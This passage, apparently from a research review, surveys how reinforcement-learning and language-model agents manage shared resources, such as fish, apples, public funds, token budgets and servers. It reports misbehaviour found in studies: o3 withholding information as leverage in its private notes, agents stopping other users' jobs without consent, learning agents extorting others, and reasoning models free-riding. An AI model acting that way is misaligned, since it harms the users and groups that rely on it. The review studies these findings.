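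Perolat and colleagues compared network sizes in a commons that can collapse, but only in an appendix. They mixed agents that had a single layer of 5 units with agents that had two layers of 32 units each. If every unit in the first layer receives the whole image, the smaller network has about 6,400 adjustable values and the larger has about 42,000. Their Schelling diagram shows whether an agent collects more with a larger network, and whether a group made up only of large networks collects more than a group of small ones. It covers only returns at the end of training, so it can't show whether larger networks deplete the apples sooner or recover sooner. Perolat and colleagues draw no conclusion from the diagram in the text of the study.

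Very few later studies have varied network size alone in a depletable commons and tracked the stock. Even the larger network tested in 2017 is tiny by current standards, so extending either study's results to today's networks would be risky.

### When patience pays for an attack

In both of Leibo and colleagues' games, agents with a higher discount factor defected more. This seems to contradict the fish war, in which more patient countries leave more fish in the sea.

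The two results are consistent because patience favors different actions in the two games. In Gathering, an attacker gives up some picking time to aim and later has the apples to itself. Suppose an attack means half an apple less now and one extra apple 25 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later apple is worth 0.78 of an apple today, so the agent does better to attack. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth only 0.07, so the agent does better to keep picking. In the fish war, a patient country does better to leave fish to breed because it later gets some of their offspring, whereas restraint in Gathering brings no such return.

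When the apples in Gathering grew back faster than one player could pick them, even the patient agents did not learn to attack, because they would have gained nothing by removing the other player.

Leibo and colleagues offer this explanation only for Gathering. Their result for Wolfpack is harder to understand, because a patient wolf should be more willing to wait for its partner.

Restraint still requires some patience. An apple that takes 100 steps to grow back is worth 0.37 of an apple today at a discount factor of 0.99, but only about 0.00003 at 0.9. An agent with the lower factor has almost no reason to spare a patch, even if it is alone on the map. Perolat and colleagues mixed agents with these two discount factors for another appendix diagram, but again did not discuss the outcome.

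Patience also supports cooperation if the other player retaliates. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) shows this for a repeated prisoner's dilemma against "tit-for-tat", a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. With the paper's payoffs, always cooperating is worth 20 and always defecting is worth −19.5 at a discount factor of 0.99. The two are equally good at 0.2, and below that defecting is better.

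Retaliation works less well in large groups. In experiments by Son and colleagues, 32 agents learned to play against their neighbours in a network, and groups with many connections mostly ended in mutual defection. The researchers argue that an agent with many neighbours rarely meets the same strategy twice in a row, which has much the same effect as a lower discount factor. Retaliation is even harder in a commons, because a fisher who answers overfishing by catching more hurts every other fisher, including those who held back.

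### Ruin and recovery during training

The lone agent that Perolat and colleagues trained on a small map learned a route close to the best possible one, although an agent moving at random sometimes picks that map bare. Training went differently for 12 agents on a large open map. Apples were plentiful for roughly the first 900 games. At first the agents moved at random and picked whatever they came across, and the group's harvest was already close to its eventual peak. Over time they learned to head for the densest patches and stopped using the beam, because it brought them no benefit.

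After about 900 games, the agents had become so good at finding apples that the apples had no time to grow back. At the worst point, the agents stripped the map about halfway through each game, and their harvest fell below half of its initial level. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 study of trade between agents, also reports that random agents usually score higher in this game than agents that have begun to learn.

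The recovery began after about 1,500 games. When apples were scarce, some agents discovered they could hit a competitor with the beam and take the apples it would have picked. They gradually learned to do this even when apples were more plentiful. The harvest rose again and ended slightly above its original level, while the agents spent more and more time out of the game.

In the lake example, this keeps the lake from running empty without any agent having to become more moderate. If the five agents that catch 12 tonnes each keep forcing one of them to sit out, the other four catch 48 tonnes in total, and the lake refills every month.

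To check whether the beam was responsible, Perolat and colleagues trained another group without it. These agents often used up the apples before the game ended, and their final sustainability was much lower. *Gossip Agents* (2026), a study of reputation among learning agents, concludes that sustainability in this game comes from excluding competitors rather than from voluntary restraint. That is right about the group as a whole, but an agent that keeps others out of a patch can then harvest it as carefully as the lone agent did.

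The recovery also depended on each new game starting with a full map, because the agents' results got worse for about 600 games in a row. Real resources do not reset this way. If a fishery collapses while its users are still learning, they may never get a second attempt.

*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) simulates thousands of agents on one large map that never resets, so they get no second attempt. The agents get no rewards. They eat to stay alive, reproduce if they keep enough energy, and pass on slightly altered copies of their neural networks. Food grows mainly next to other food, as in the commons game, but a little also appears at random.

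The system collapsed in three of the five runs. In the surviving run that Hamon and colleagues analysed most closely, food and population grew, then the agents brought the food close to extinction. After that, some agents began staying in one place and waiting for the food around them to spread. The researchers tested 50 agents from the end of this run, one at a time, and 9 of them ate less readily when food was abundant than when it was scarce. They became greedier when other agents arrived, although the group later slowed down again.

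Restraint can therefore evolve without resets, but fewer than half of the runs lasted long enough to observe it. Even in those runs, the food may have lasted because the population shrinks when food runs short, rather than because the agents ate carefully. A smaller population puts less pressure on the food, which is also how the beam reduces pressure.

A simpler model isolates the effect of learning speed. In *Consequences of Optimality* (Das, 2021), 25 agents each search for the most valuable combination of ten items, and every item they choose uses up some of a resource. When all the agents eventually found the best combination, the most heavily used resource ran out after about 1,600 rounds of search. When some agents found it faster, that resource ran out after about 1,200 rounds. When most agents settled for a good combination rather than the best one, they stayed well below the limit,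 partly because they spread their demand over different items. Resources never grow back in this model and the agents can't react to depletion, so the model can't show a recovery.

### A newer algorithm that never recovers

If enough training always led to recovery, a designer could simply train for longer. But the recovery seems to depend on the learning algorithm.

Perolat and colleagues used a deep Q-network (DQN), in which an agent estimates the long-run reward of each action. Many researchers now prefer proximal policy optimization (PPO), which directly adjusts how likely the agent is to take each action, in small steps. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) compares the two in the commons game. The DQN agents went through the same collapse and recovery as in the 2017 study. The PPO agents also went through a collapse, but they kept overharvesting even after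 prolonged training.

The study points out that DQN stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly, while PPO learns only from recent experience of its current behaviour, which it then discards. Once every agent is stripping the map, PPO agents see little besides stripped maps. This may be why they don't escape this pattern, but the algorithms also differ in other ways, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of this difference.

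PPO agents can learn to preserve apples. Guo and colleagues, who also used PPO, tested several steps between purely selfish rewards and a shared reward. When another agent's apple counted a quarter as much as an agent's own, the group on the open map earned only 70, compared with 67 for selfish agents. It earned 283 when the weight was a half and 393 when it was three quarters, close to the 420 earned with a shared reward. The learning algorithm was the same throughout, so the more selfish agents failed to harvest sustainably because of their rewards rather than a lack of skill.

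A group that has learned restraint is also vulnerable to a single selfish agent. Guo and colleagues found that one such agent on the open map severely reduced the cooperative agents' returns, because it took the last apple in a patch and nothing grew there again. Hardin expected a single selfish user to have this effect on a commons.

Memory has not solved the problem either. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) tests agents that care how others are doing but can't observe the others' rewards. In Commons Harvest, a later version of the commons game, agents whose networks carry memory from one step to the next produced less than agents that react only to what they currently see. The study doubled the training of the agents with memory to 14 million frames to check whether they needed more practice. Most of them barely changed after the first 7 million, and one version ended up in constant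 beam fights. Only a comparison agent that could observe the others' rewards kept improving.

A designer therefore has to test the particular algorithm, because the algorithm that is strongest in general won't necessarily manage a commons best.

### Agents that expect others to learn

The selfish agents described so far all treat the other agents as part of the environment. They may learn that apples disappear quickly, but not that their own behaviour is teaching the others to pick faster. A learning-aware agent chooses its actions partly for their effect on what the others will learn, which researchers call opponent shaping.

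In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) gave an agent a memory that spans many games, so it could observe how its opponent changed between them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this agent learned to extort ordinary learners by cooperating just enough to make cooperation worthwhile for them while keeping the larger share for itself.

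Two extorting agents pushed each other into cooperating, but only if they had also trained against ordinary learners. When all the agents were learning-aware, they kept defecting against each other, because none had an opponent whose learning it could observe and influence.

Agents that looked further ahead did not always do better. Meulemans and colleagues also examined LOLA, an earlier method in which an agent simulates its opponent's next learning steps. Two LOLA agents cooperated when they simulated a few steps. When they simulated many, each tried to extort the other and both did badly, because the simulated opponent had become easy to extort and no longer resembled the real one.

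Information about other agents can also reduce cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), agents played half their games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, and had to work out from the opponent's moves which kind they were facing. These agents learned to cooperate. When the researchers told the agents which kind of opponent they had, or trained them only against another learner, they ended up defecting against each other. Weis and colleagues conclude that cooperation requires agents to be able to adapt during a game, because this gives their opponents a reason to influence them.

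Son and colleagues found a similar pattern in groups whose members could choose their partners. Agents that knew only a partner's last move often cooperated. When they also knew who the partner was, the share of games in which both cooperated fell below 30%. Defectors could pick out the agents that always cooperated and avoid those that retaliated. When agents had a record of the partner's last five or ten moves, mutual cooperation rose above 50% again.

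These results all come from a game with two options and no stock of a shared resource. Meulemans and colleagues also tested their agents in a two-player game in which apples grow faster if somebody cleans a polluted river. The learning-aware agents got ordinary learners to do more of the cleaning, and shared the work more fairly among themselves. This game is closer to a commons, but the players' problem is getting each other to clean the river, and picking apples does not stop new ones from growing.

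The most direct test in a depletable commons comes from Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. Their method changes the quantity that tells an agent whether to repeat an action. This quantity is the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than what the agent could expect on average in that situation. For two agents, the new quantity is

own advantage now + weight × discount factor × (sum of own past advantages) × (other's advantage now),

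where older advantages count for less. If things have gone well for the agent so far, the sum is positive, and the agent becomes more likely to take actions that benefit the other. If things have gone badly, it becomes more likely to take actions that harm the other.

Suppose sparing an apple has an advantage of −0.1 for the agent and 0.5 for its neighbour, and the weight and the discount factor are both 1. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the result is −0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the agent learns to spare the apple. If they add up to −2, the result is −1.1, and the agent learns to take the apple. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat.

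Duque and colleagues then trained agents for a version of Commons Harvest with seven players and six bushes. In the test, five copies of the trained agent shared the map with two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a baseline agent with a billion steps of training scores 1, the new agents averaged 1.63, and the best of the other methods reached 0.94. They also kept more bushes alive for longer than ordinary PPO agents did. However, the score comes from the best of ten training runs, so a developer should not expect to match it in a single attempt. The training also uses the other agents' rewards, which companies that develop their agents separately may not share.

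*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) had already found that, in games played on a map, shaping tends to lead to more prosocial outcomes than ordinary learning. It also warned that people could use shaping to do harm. Researchers have since applied Duque and colleagues' method to language models, in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), and to investment decisions, in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026).

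The weight in the formula strongly affected what the agents in Commons Harvest learned. With a weight of 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate the apples as fast as they could. With a weight of 2, most runs produced agents that walked fixed rounds and ate only some of the apples on each bush. The agents with the record score had a weight of 1, and each guarded a bush, ate from it with moderate restraint, and fired at any agent that came near. Guarding probably did best because the two exploiters would have eaten any apples left on unguarded bushes.

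## Testing language-model agents at different levels of capability

Since language models usually don't learn during a game, most studies of their capability compare already trained models. Their findings conflict. In GovSim, the most capable models of 2024 sustained the shared fish stock longest. But in games where players pay into a common fund, models trained to reason at length often gave less than models without that training.

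### Larger models kept the lake going longer

Piatti and colleagues ran GovSim with fifteen models, five times in each of its three versions (fish, grass and clean water). The table shows some of the results, averaged over all three.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival (months) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 1.0 | 17% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 26% |
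| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 30% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 52% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 55% |

The small models emptied every resource in the first month. Even the best model, GPT-4o, failed to sustain the resource in nearly half of its runs. Size alone didn't help much, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 did no better than the 8-billion one. The models did better with fish than with grass or water, although the arithmetic is the same. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fish version is easier because an agent has to track only one quantity, while a shepherd has to track both sheep and grass.

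GovSim's agents can't talk until after their first catch, so a group that takes everything in the first month never gets to talk. Talking helped the groups that got that far. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions for the four most successful models, overuse rose by 22%. They also tested groups of four GPT-4o agents by adding a newcomer after three months and telling it to care only about its own profit, which cut the share of runs that lasted the full year from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

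A year later, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fish version with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o lasted twelve months in every run, and the small models again failed within two months. Of the models they added, DeepSeek-V3 lasted the full year with an efficiency of 99.5%, while GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month. A perfect record may be luck, since three runs is even fewer than GovSim's usual five. GPT-4o also kept the fish alive partly by leaving many of them uncaught, so its efficiency was only 59%.

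Curvo and colleagues then mixed strong and weak models. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived for the full year in every run. Groups with three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents lasted 6.3 months on average, and those with two and three lasted one month. The weak agents cut their catches once the strong ones explained the problem, but by then there was often too little left to save. Four GPT-4-turbo agents, which had a perfect record among themselves, lasted only 3.7 months when grouped with one GPT-4o-mini agent. A model's record in groups of its own copies therefore doesn't show how it performs alongside agents that overfish.

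Newer models still sometimes overuse shared resources. In Rehm's study, groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents without laws collapsed early, although extended reasoning helped a group survive. Most 2026 studies that use GovSim test something other than capability. For example, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* fills each team with copies of one model (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B or Llama-3.3-70B) so that differences in ability cannot turn some agents into leaders and others into exploiters.

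### Reasoning models that gave less

The best-known evidence in the other direction comes from Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. They used a public goods game, in which agents pay into a common fund instead of taking from a common stock. Seven copies of a model play fifteen rounds. In each round, an agent:

1. joins either a group whose members can sanction each other or a group without sanctions;
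2. receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its group's fund, which the program multiplies by 1.6 and splits equally among the group's members;
3. if it chose the group with sanctions, receives 20 more tokens, which it can keep or spend on the other members. One token buys either a reward that gives another member 1 token or a punishment that costs another member 3.

If all seven join the same group, a token paid into the fund returns 0.23 tokens to each member. The giver loses 0.77, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. Each agent ends a round with 52 tokens if everybody pays in everything, and with 40 if nobody pays in anything. (Both figures assume that nobody spends tokens on sanctions.)

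The researchers gave the agents no goal beyond the rules of the game. The agents couldn't talk, and the program shuffled their names every round, so no agent could build a reputation. In the table, a free-rider is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer. The figures for people come from a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues, on which the game is based.

| Players | Average payment (of 20) | Chose sanctions | Free-riders | Punishments per reward | Tokens earned per round |
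|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (at the end) | near 0% (at the end) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
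| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Every ordinary model contributed more than every reasoning model. Among the reasoning models, only o1-mini steadily reduced its contributions towards zero. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept contributing a fixed, moderate amount, such as 10 tokens, whatever the other agents did. The other two reasoning models alternated between large and small contributions, though the researchers could afford only one run of each.

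The title's claim is weaker when we compare the same model at different levels of reasoning. As o3-mini's reasoning effort rose from low to high, it punished more and its payments rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, but it earned less. Punishment explains at least part of the drop in earnings. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from its target. At medium effort, where every agent joined the group with sanctions, the payments alone would have left each agent with 46.6 tokens a round, but the agents earned 41.5.

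To enforce cooperation, every model also rewarded others more often than it punished them, whereas people punished more often. GPT-4o never punished and earned the most, even though Llama-3.3-70B contributed far more.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also tested two models under other conditions, with a single run of each. Llama-3.3-70B still contributed almost all of its tokens. When the researchers raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, which makes contributing less costly, o1-mini's average contribution fell to 1.4 tokens. When they described the game as a community project, o1-mini's share of free-riders fell from 69% to 46%.

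*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found that reasoning may not be the cause. Each model was told to maximise its own points in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. When the models played each game only once, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected, and Gemini did so whether its reasoning was on or off. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games, though not necessarily out of goodwill. In some cases, it worked out which action was better for it and then chose at random to remain unpredictable.

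The newer models defected because defecting earns the most points in a single round. On a scale where 0 means everybody defects and 1 means everybody cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 in single games and 0.59 when they played the same opponents repeatedly. Sharing a lake is more like the repeated games, so a model that defects in a single round may still use the lake sparingly.

This also helps explain why the two lines of research reach different results. In GovSim, an agent has to work out how many fish can be caught without depleting the lake, and stronger models are better at that. In a public goods game, the rules already state the payoff of each choice, and the calculation that stronger models do well favours keeping the tokens.

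### Strategies written as code

All these groups are small. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied larger ones by asking Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe strategies in words and then turn them into programs, which can play each other without further calls to the models. For each of three games, each model wrote 512 strategies with a collective attitude and 512 with a selfish one, making 9,216 in total.

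In one of the games, n users share a common stock. Each round, a restrained user takes 1/(2n) of the stock and a greedy one takes 1/n. If everyone is restrained, half the stock remains and grows back completely, but nothing remains if everyone is greedy. One greedy user in a group of 4 lowers the next round's stock by 16%, compared with only 0.8% in a group of 64, so each user in the large group has much less reason to hold back.

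Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 people who each choose a model and an attitude for their assistant. After every few games, each person looks at another person at random and is more likely to copy that person's choice if it earned more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, total earnings in groups of 4 were at 91% of the possible range, and 56% of people used the collective attitude. In groups of 64, earnings were at 15% of the range, and 19% of people used the collective attitude.

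If 56% of people choose the collective attitude, about one in ten groups of 4 will by chance consist entirely of such people. These groups earn well, and others copy them. A group of 64 will practically never consist entirely of such people, so the highest earners are the selfish members of mixed groups.

The experiment compares models, instructions and group sizes, but it can't show the effect of greater capability because all three models are small, fast versions and the researchers kept their reasoning effort low. It does show that tests in small groups can be misleading. Gemini's strategies did well in groups of 4 with any mix of attitudes, but in groups of 64 they reached only half of the possible range, even when all of them were collective.

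### Three reasons for taking too much

An agent that catches 20 tonnes from a full lake in the first month, twice its share, may not understand how the fish regrow. It may understand but want more than its share. Or it may expect each of the other four agents to take 20 tonnes, in which case they would catch most of the fish it left. The catch is the same in all three cases, but the first calls for an explanation, the second for a penalty, and the third for assurance about what the others will do. Three tests can distinguish these causes.

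| Test | Does not understand regrowth | Understands and defects | Expects others to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has the lake to itself | Overfishes | Holds back | Holds back |
| The program tells the agent the sustainable catch | Improves | Changes little | Changes little |
| The agent knows that the others will always take 10 tonnes each | Overfishes | Overfishes | Holds back |

(A very impatient agent would also overfish when alone, so the first test can't separate impatience from ignorance.)

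Piatti and colleagues ran a version of the second test. Each month, they added a sentence to each agent's memory giving the most that every agent could take without shrinking the resource. Groups survived four months longer on average. In Curvo and colleagues' runs, groups of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Llama-3 models went from collapsing within two months to lasting the full year, and GPT-4o-mini reached an efficiency of 100%. GPT-4o's efficiency rose from 59% to 97%, so it had probably caught too few fish because it lacked the correct limit, which was also why weaker models had caught too many.

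This is good evidence that many weak models failed because they could not work out the limit. But every agent received the same sentence, which also gave them a common target and may have led each agent to expect that the others had been given the limit too. Giving the sentence to only one agent would separate these effects.

Piatti and colleagues also gave the models 150 short problems on each of four skills, such as predicting the stock or calculating the sustainable catch. Differences in these scores accounted for 69% to 92% of the differences in survival time. However, models that are good at one skill tend to be good at the others, so we can't tell which skill matters.

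Curvo and colleagues kept the mathematics the same but replaced the fish with rubbish that housemates have to clear. Nearly all the models lasted the full twelve months, including some that had emptied the lake in one month. This result is harder to explain by poor arithmetic, though perhaps the models did not need to calculate, because clearing rubbish is the obvious thing to do.

For the newer models in single-round games, the evidence favours the second cause. When Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the reasons models gave for their choices, self-interest came up constantly and misunderstanding of the rules almost never did. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, o1-mini likewise wrote that paying nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". A model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice, but here the reasons and the choices agree.

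Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues simulated a shared energy reserve. When energy was scarce, groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 agents ran the reserve down, although selfish households would have preserved it if they were patient. The researchers conclude that the agents behaved like impatient users. But each agent could not see how much the others contributed or withdrew, so the agents may also have expected others to drain the reserve first.

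*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of reasoning in GovSim without communication. Agents that predicted the others' moves and then chose their best response had a total gain of 207, compared with 400 for agents that worked out from the shared situation how to divide the resource and then took their own part. Yuan and colleagues argue that copies of one model make the same prediction about each other and respond in the same way, so if all five expect the others to leave some fish, all five take more. The result shows that thinking about others can be a handicap, but the better method also told agents to divide what they cannot share, so the two methods differed in more than what agents expected of each other.

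### Withholding help that costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, came closer to the third test with a game that has no shared resource stock. Ten copies of a model each have two tasks at a time, and each task requires four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. An agent can ask for a piece, send one or submit a finished task. Sending carries no penalty, and the sender keeps its own copy. All agents have instructions to maximise the group's total revenue, so none has a reason to refuse a request.

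Yadav and colleagues separated ability from willingness by having a program handle one half of the exchange at a time. When the program sends every requested piece automatically, a poor result must come from an agent that asks or submits badly. A poor result when the program makes all the requests suggests that the agent isn't sending pieces. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the number completed with perfect play.

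| Model | Normal game | Program sends | Program asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 89% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 80% | 91% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 92% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 76% | 71% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 95% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 26% | 86% |
| o3 | 17% | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 14% | 30% |

The more capable o3 did much worse than o3-mini. Across all eight models, performance had almost no correlation (r = 0.16) with scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. Eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship in either direction, but the results show that a high rank doesn't guarantee cooperation.

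The model o3 clearly understood the tasks, since it did almost perfectly when the program sent the information. It often treated information as something to bargain with, and called one piece "a great bargaining chip". About 39% of its private notes contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, while the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained none.

The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to cooperate is weaker. In the normal game, it answered 95% of requests, and it completed far fewer tasks when the program asked on its behalf than when it asked for itself. Automating the requests seems to have changed how it behaved, perhaps because so many arrived at once. A low score in that column therefore does not always mean that a model was unwilling to cooperate.

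Different remedies worked for different models. A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output, and an explicit list of steps (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit at once) raised it by 83%. GPT-5-mini gained more from the list, which doubled its output, than from the bonus. When the researchers hid the other agents' revenues, along with public messages and the agents' own earlier notes, o3-mini improved by 29%, but Claude Sonnet 4 got 15% worse.

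Information doesn't run out when agents share it, so this game can't show how o3 would treat a resource that can run out, such as a fishery. It does show that an agent can harm its group without gaining anything, which we wouldn't expect from either ignorance or ordinary self-interest.

### What late-2026 models do with budgets and servers

Most of the models discussed so far are from 2024 and 2025 or are small versions of later ones, and there is no good reason to assume the strongest models of late 2026 behave like them. Two recent studies test much stronger models, but on shared budgets and servers rather than a stock that regrows.

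In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), 4 to 16 researchers each have an agent that runs jobs overnight. The agents share a budget of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) that is too small for all the jobs. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the value of the best possible plan.

| | One agent serves everyone | One agent per user, with messages | One agent per user, no messages |
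|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

The stronger model did better in every arrangement, but both models lost more than half of their score when each user had a separate agent. Inactivity was a bigger problem than greed. In teams of four, 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents and 66% of Sonnet 5 agents did something, but in teams of sixteen only 25% and 10% did. Scores also tended to be lower when agents used tokens on jobs that never finished.

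GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times a night, while Opus 5 never did. Nights with such interference usually had higher scores than nights without it in the same scenario. Respecting everyone's jobs can leave the budget spread too thinly, so it partly conflicted with using the resource well.

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), the agents did act, but all in the same way. Sixteen agents each have one job to finish before a deadline and can send it to either of two servers. The larger server has just recovered from a failure, but the status report still lists it as down. In one test, the researchers showed the nine agents with unfinished jobs a record of a successful request to the larger server. In the last round, the larger server could process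 six jobs and the smaller one two, so the group could finish eight of the nine.

Given that record and a description of how the server might recover, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose the larger server every time. Six jobs went through and the smaller server stood idle. Even a selfish agent would have done better to choose the smaller server, where it was certain to succeed, because it had only a two-in-three chance at the larger one with the other eight there. The agents overcrowded the larger server because they did not anticipate that their copies would make the same choice.

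After Ezaki and colleagues shared such a record, all five models they tested left capacity unused, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents faced congestion rather than depletion, so the ratio of capacity to agents, which Johnson emphasises, may matter too. Ezaki and colleagues also gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents spread across the two servers and finished more jobs when each agent in a group had a different number than when they all had the same one.

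## Testing the same agents under abundance and scarcity

Five hypothetical agents each catch 10 tonnes of fish a month, whatever state the lake is in. If the lake holds 100 tonnes, no group could do better. If it holds 90, they run out of fish in the fourth month. If it holds 120, they could catch another 10 tonnes every month without shrinking the stock. A researcher who tested these agents on only one lake would report excellent management, collapse or waste, depending on the lake.

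Scarcity affects a server differently. If the same five agents each send 10 requests to a server that can process 45 per round, they overload it by five requests. In the next round it can process 45 again, so the agents lose the same small amount each time, while a similar shortage on the lake costs them all the fish. A result about congestion therefore doesn't tell us what the same agents would do to a stock that can run out. (Conflict can depend on supply too. In Gathering, patient agents learned to shoot each other only when apples were scarce.)

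### Congestion and the crossover at half a place per agent

Johnson tested congestion with seven small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters each. The models share a resource with one to six places. In each round, an agent either requests a place or holds back, and the resource overloads if requests outnumber places.

The models don't read any instructions. Each receives a list of how many agents made requests in recent rounds, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next number. A program adds up the probabilities that the model gives to every number within the capacity. The sum, f, is the model's forecast of the chance that the next round's requests will fit. The agent then requests a place with probability

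d · f + (1 − d) · (1 − f),

where d is the agent's disposition, a number between 0 and 1. An agent with a disposition of 1 follows its forecast, and an agent with a disposition of 0 does the opposite.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

1. identical agents that choose independently;
2. identical agents whose dispositions adapt through trial and error;
3. different models without adaptation;
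4. different models with adaptation;
5. different models with adaptation that also sense each other's dispositions and form groups.

When there were few places, level 1 overloaded the resource least often and level 2 most often. With four or more places, levels 4 and 5 did best, and they almost never overloaded it once there were more than 0.6 places per agent. The ranking reversed near half a place per agent, and the same happened with 11 and 15 agents.

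Forming groups also had opposite effects under scarcity and abundance. With 15 agents, it reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points at 0.4 places per agent and increased it by 8.9 points at 0.67. Johnson attributes this to group size. Seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent left on its own. Three agents moving together cause smaller swings in demand than seven would, which helps when places are scarce. When places are plentiful, the same groups still cause larger swings than agents acting separately.

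This reversal is Johnson's basis for saying that everything depends on the ratio of places to agents, but the comparison with level 1 is not quite fair. Level 1 appears in the study as a group of identical language models, but each agent is in effect a weighted coin, and Johnson set its chance of requesting a place to the number of places divided by seven. With two places, each agent requests one with probability 2/7. The chance that at most two agents do so is

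(5/7)⁷ + 7 · (2/7) · (5/7)⁶ + 21 · (2/7)² · (5/7)⁵ = 0.095 + 0.266 + 0.319 = 0.68,

so the resource overloads in 32% of rounds. With five places, it overloads only if six or seven agents make requests, which happens in 36% of rounds. The table compares this group with seven agents that ignore the capacity and each flip a fair coin.

| Places | Overload if agents request at a rate of places ÷ 7 | Overload if agents always request half the time |
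|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The ranking of these two groups also reverses between three and four places, or about half a place per agent, although neither group has any intelligence. Average demand from the fair coins is 3.5 places regardless of how many are available, which far exceeds one place but fits easily within six.

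Johnson's more sophisticated groups, levels 4 and 5, start out in much the same way, with dispositions evenly spaced from 0 to 1. If all seven models made the same forecast, the formula would give an average demand of exactly 3.5, because agents that tend to follow the forecast would be balanced by agents that tend to do the opposite. In practice the forecasts differ and the dispositions change over time, but Johnson reports that demand in level 5 stayed around three to four even when there was room for more. Much of the crossover may therefore come from demand that does not adjust to supply.

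This matters for Johnson's practical advice that a city with seven electric vehicles and two charging stations should run identical cheap software. That software would need both numbers and would still overload the stations in about a third of rounds.

The levels also differ in diversity, adaptation and sensing, but none uses stronger models than another. So the experiment can't show that "increasing intelligence" makes congestion worse, although the study's title suggests it does.

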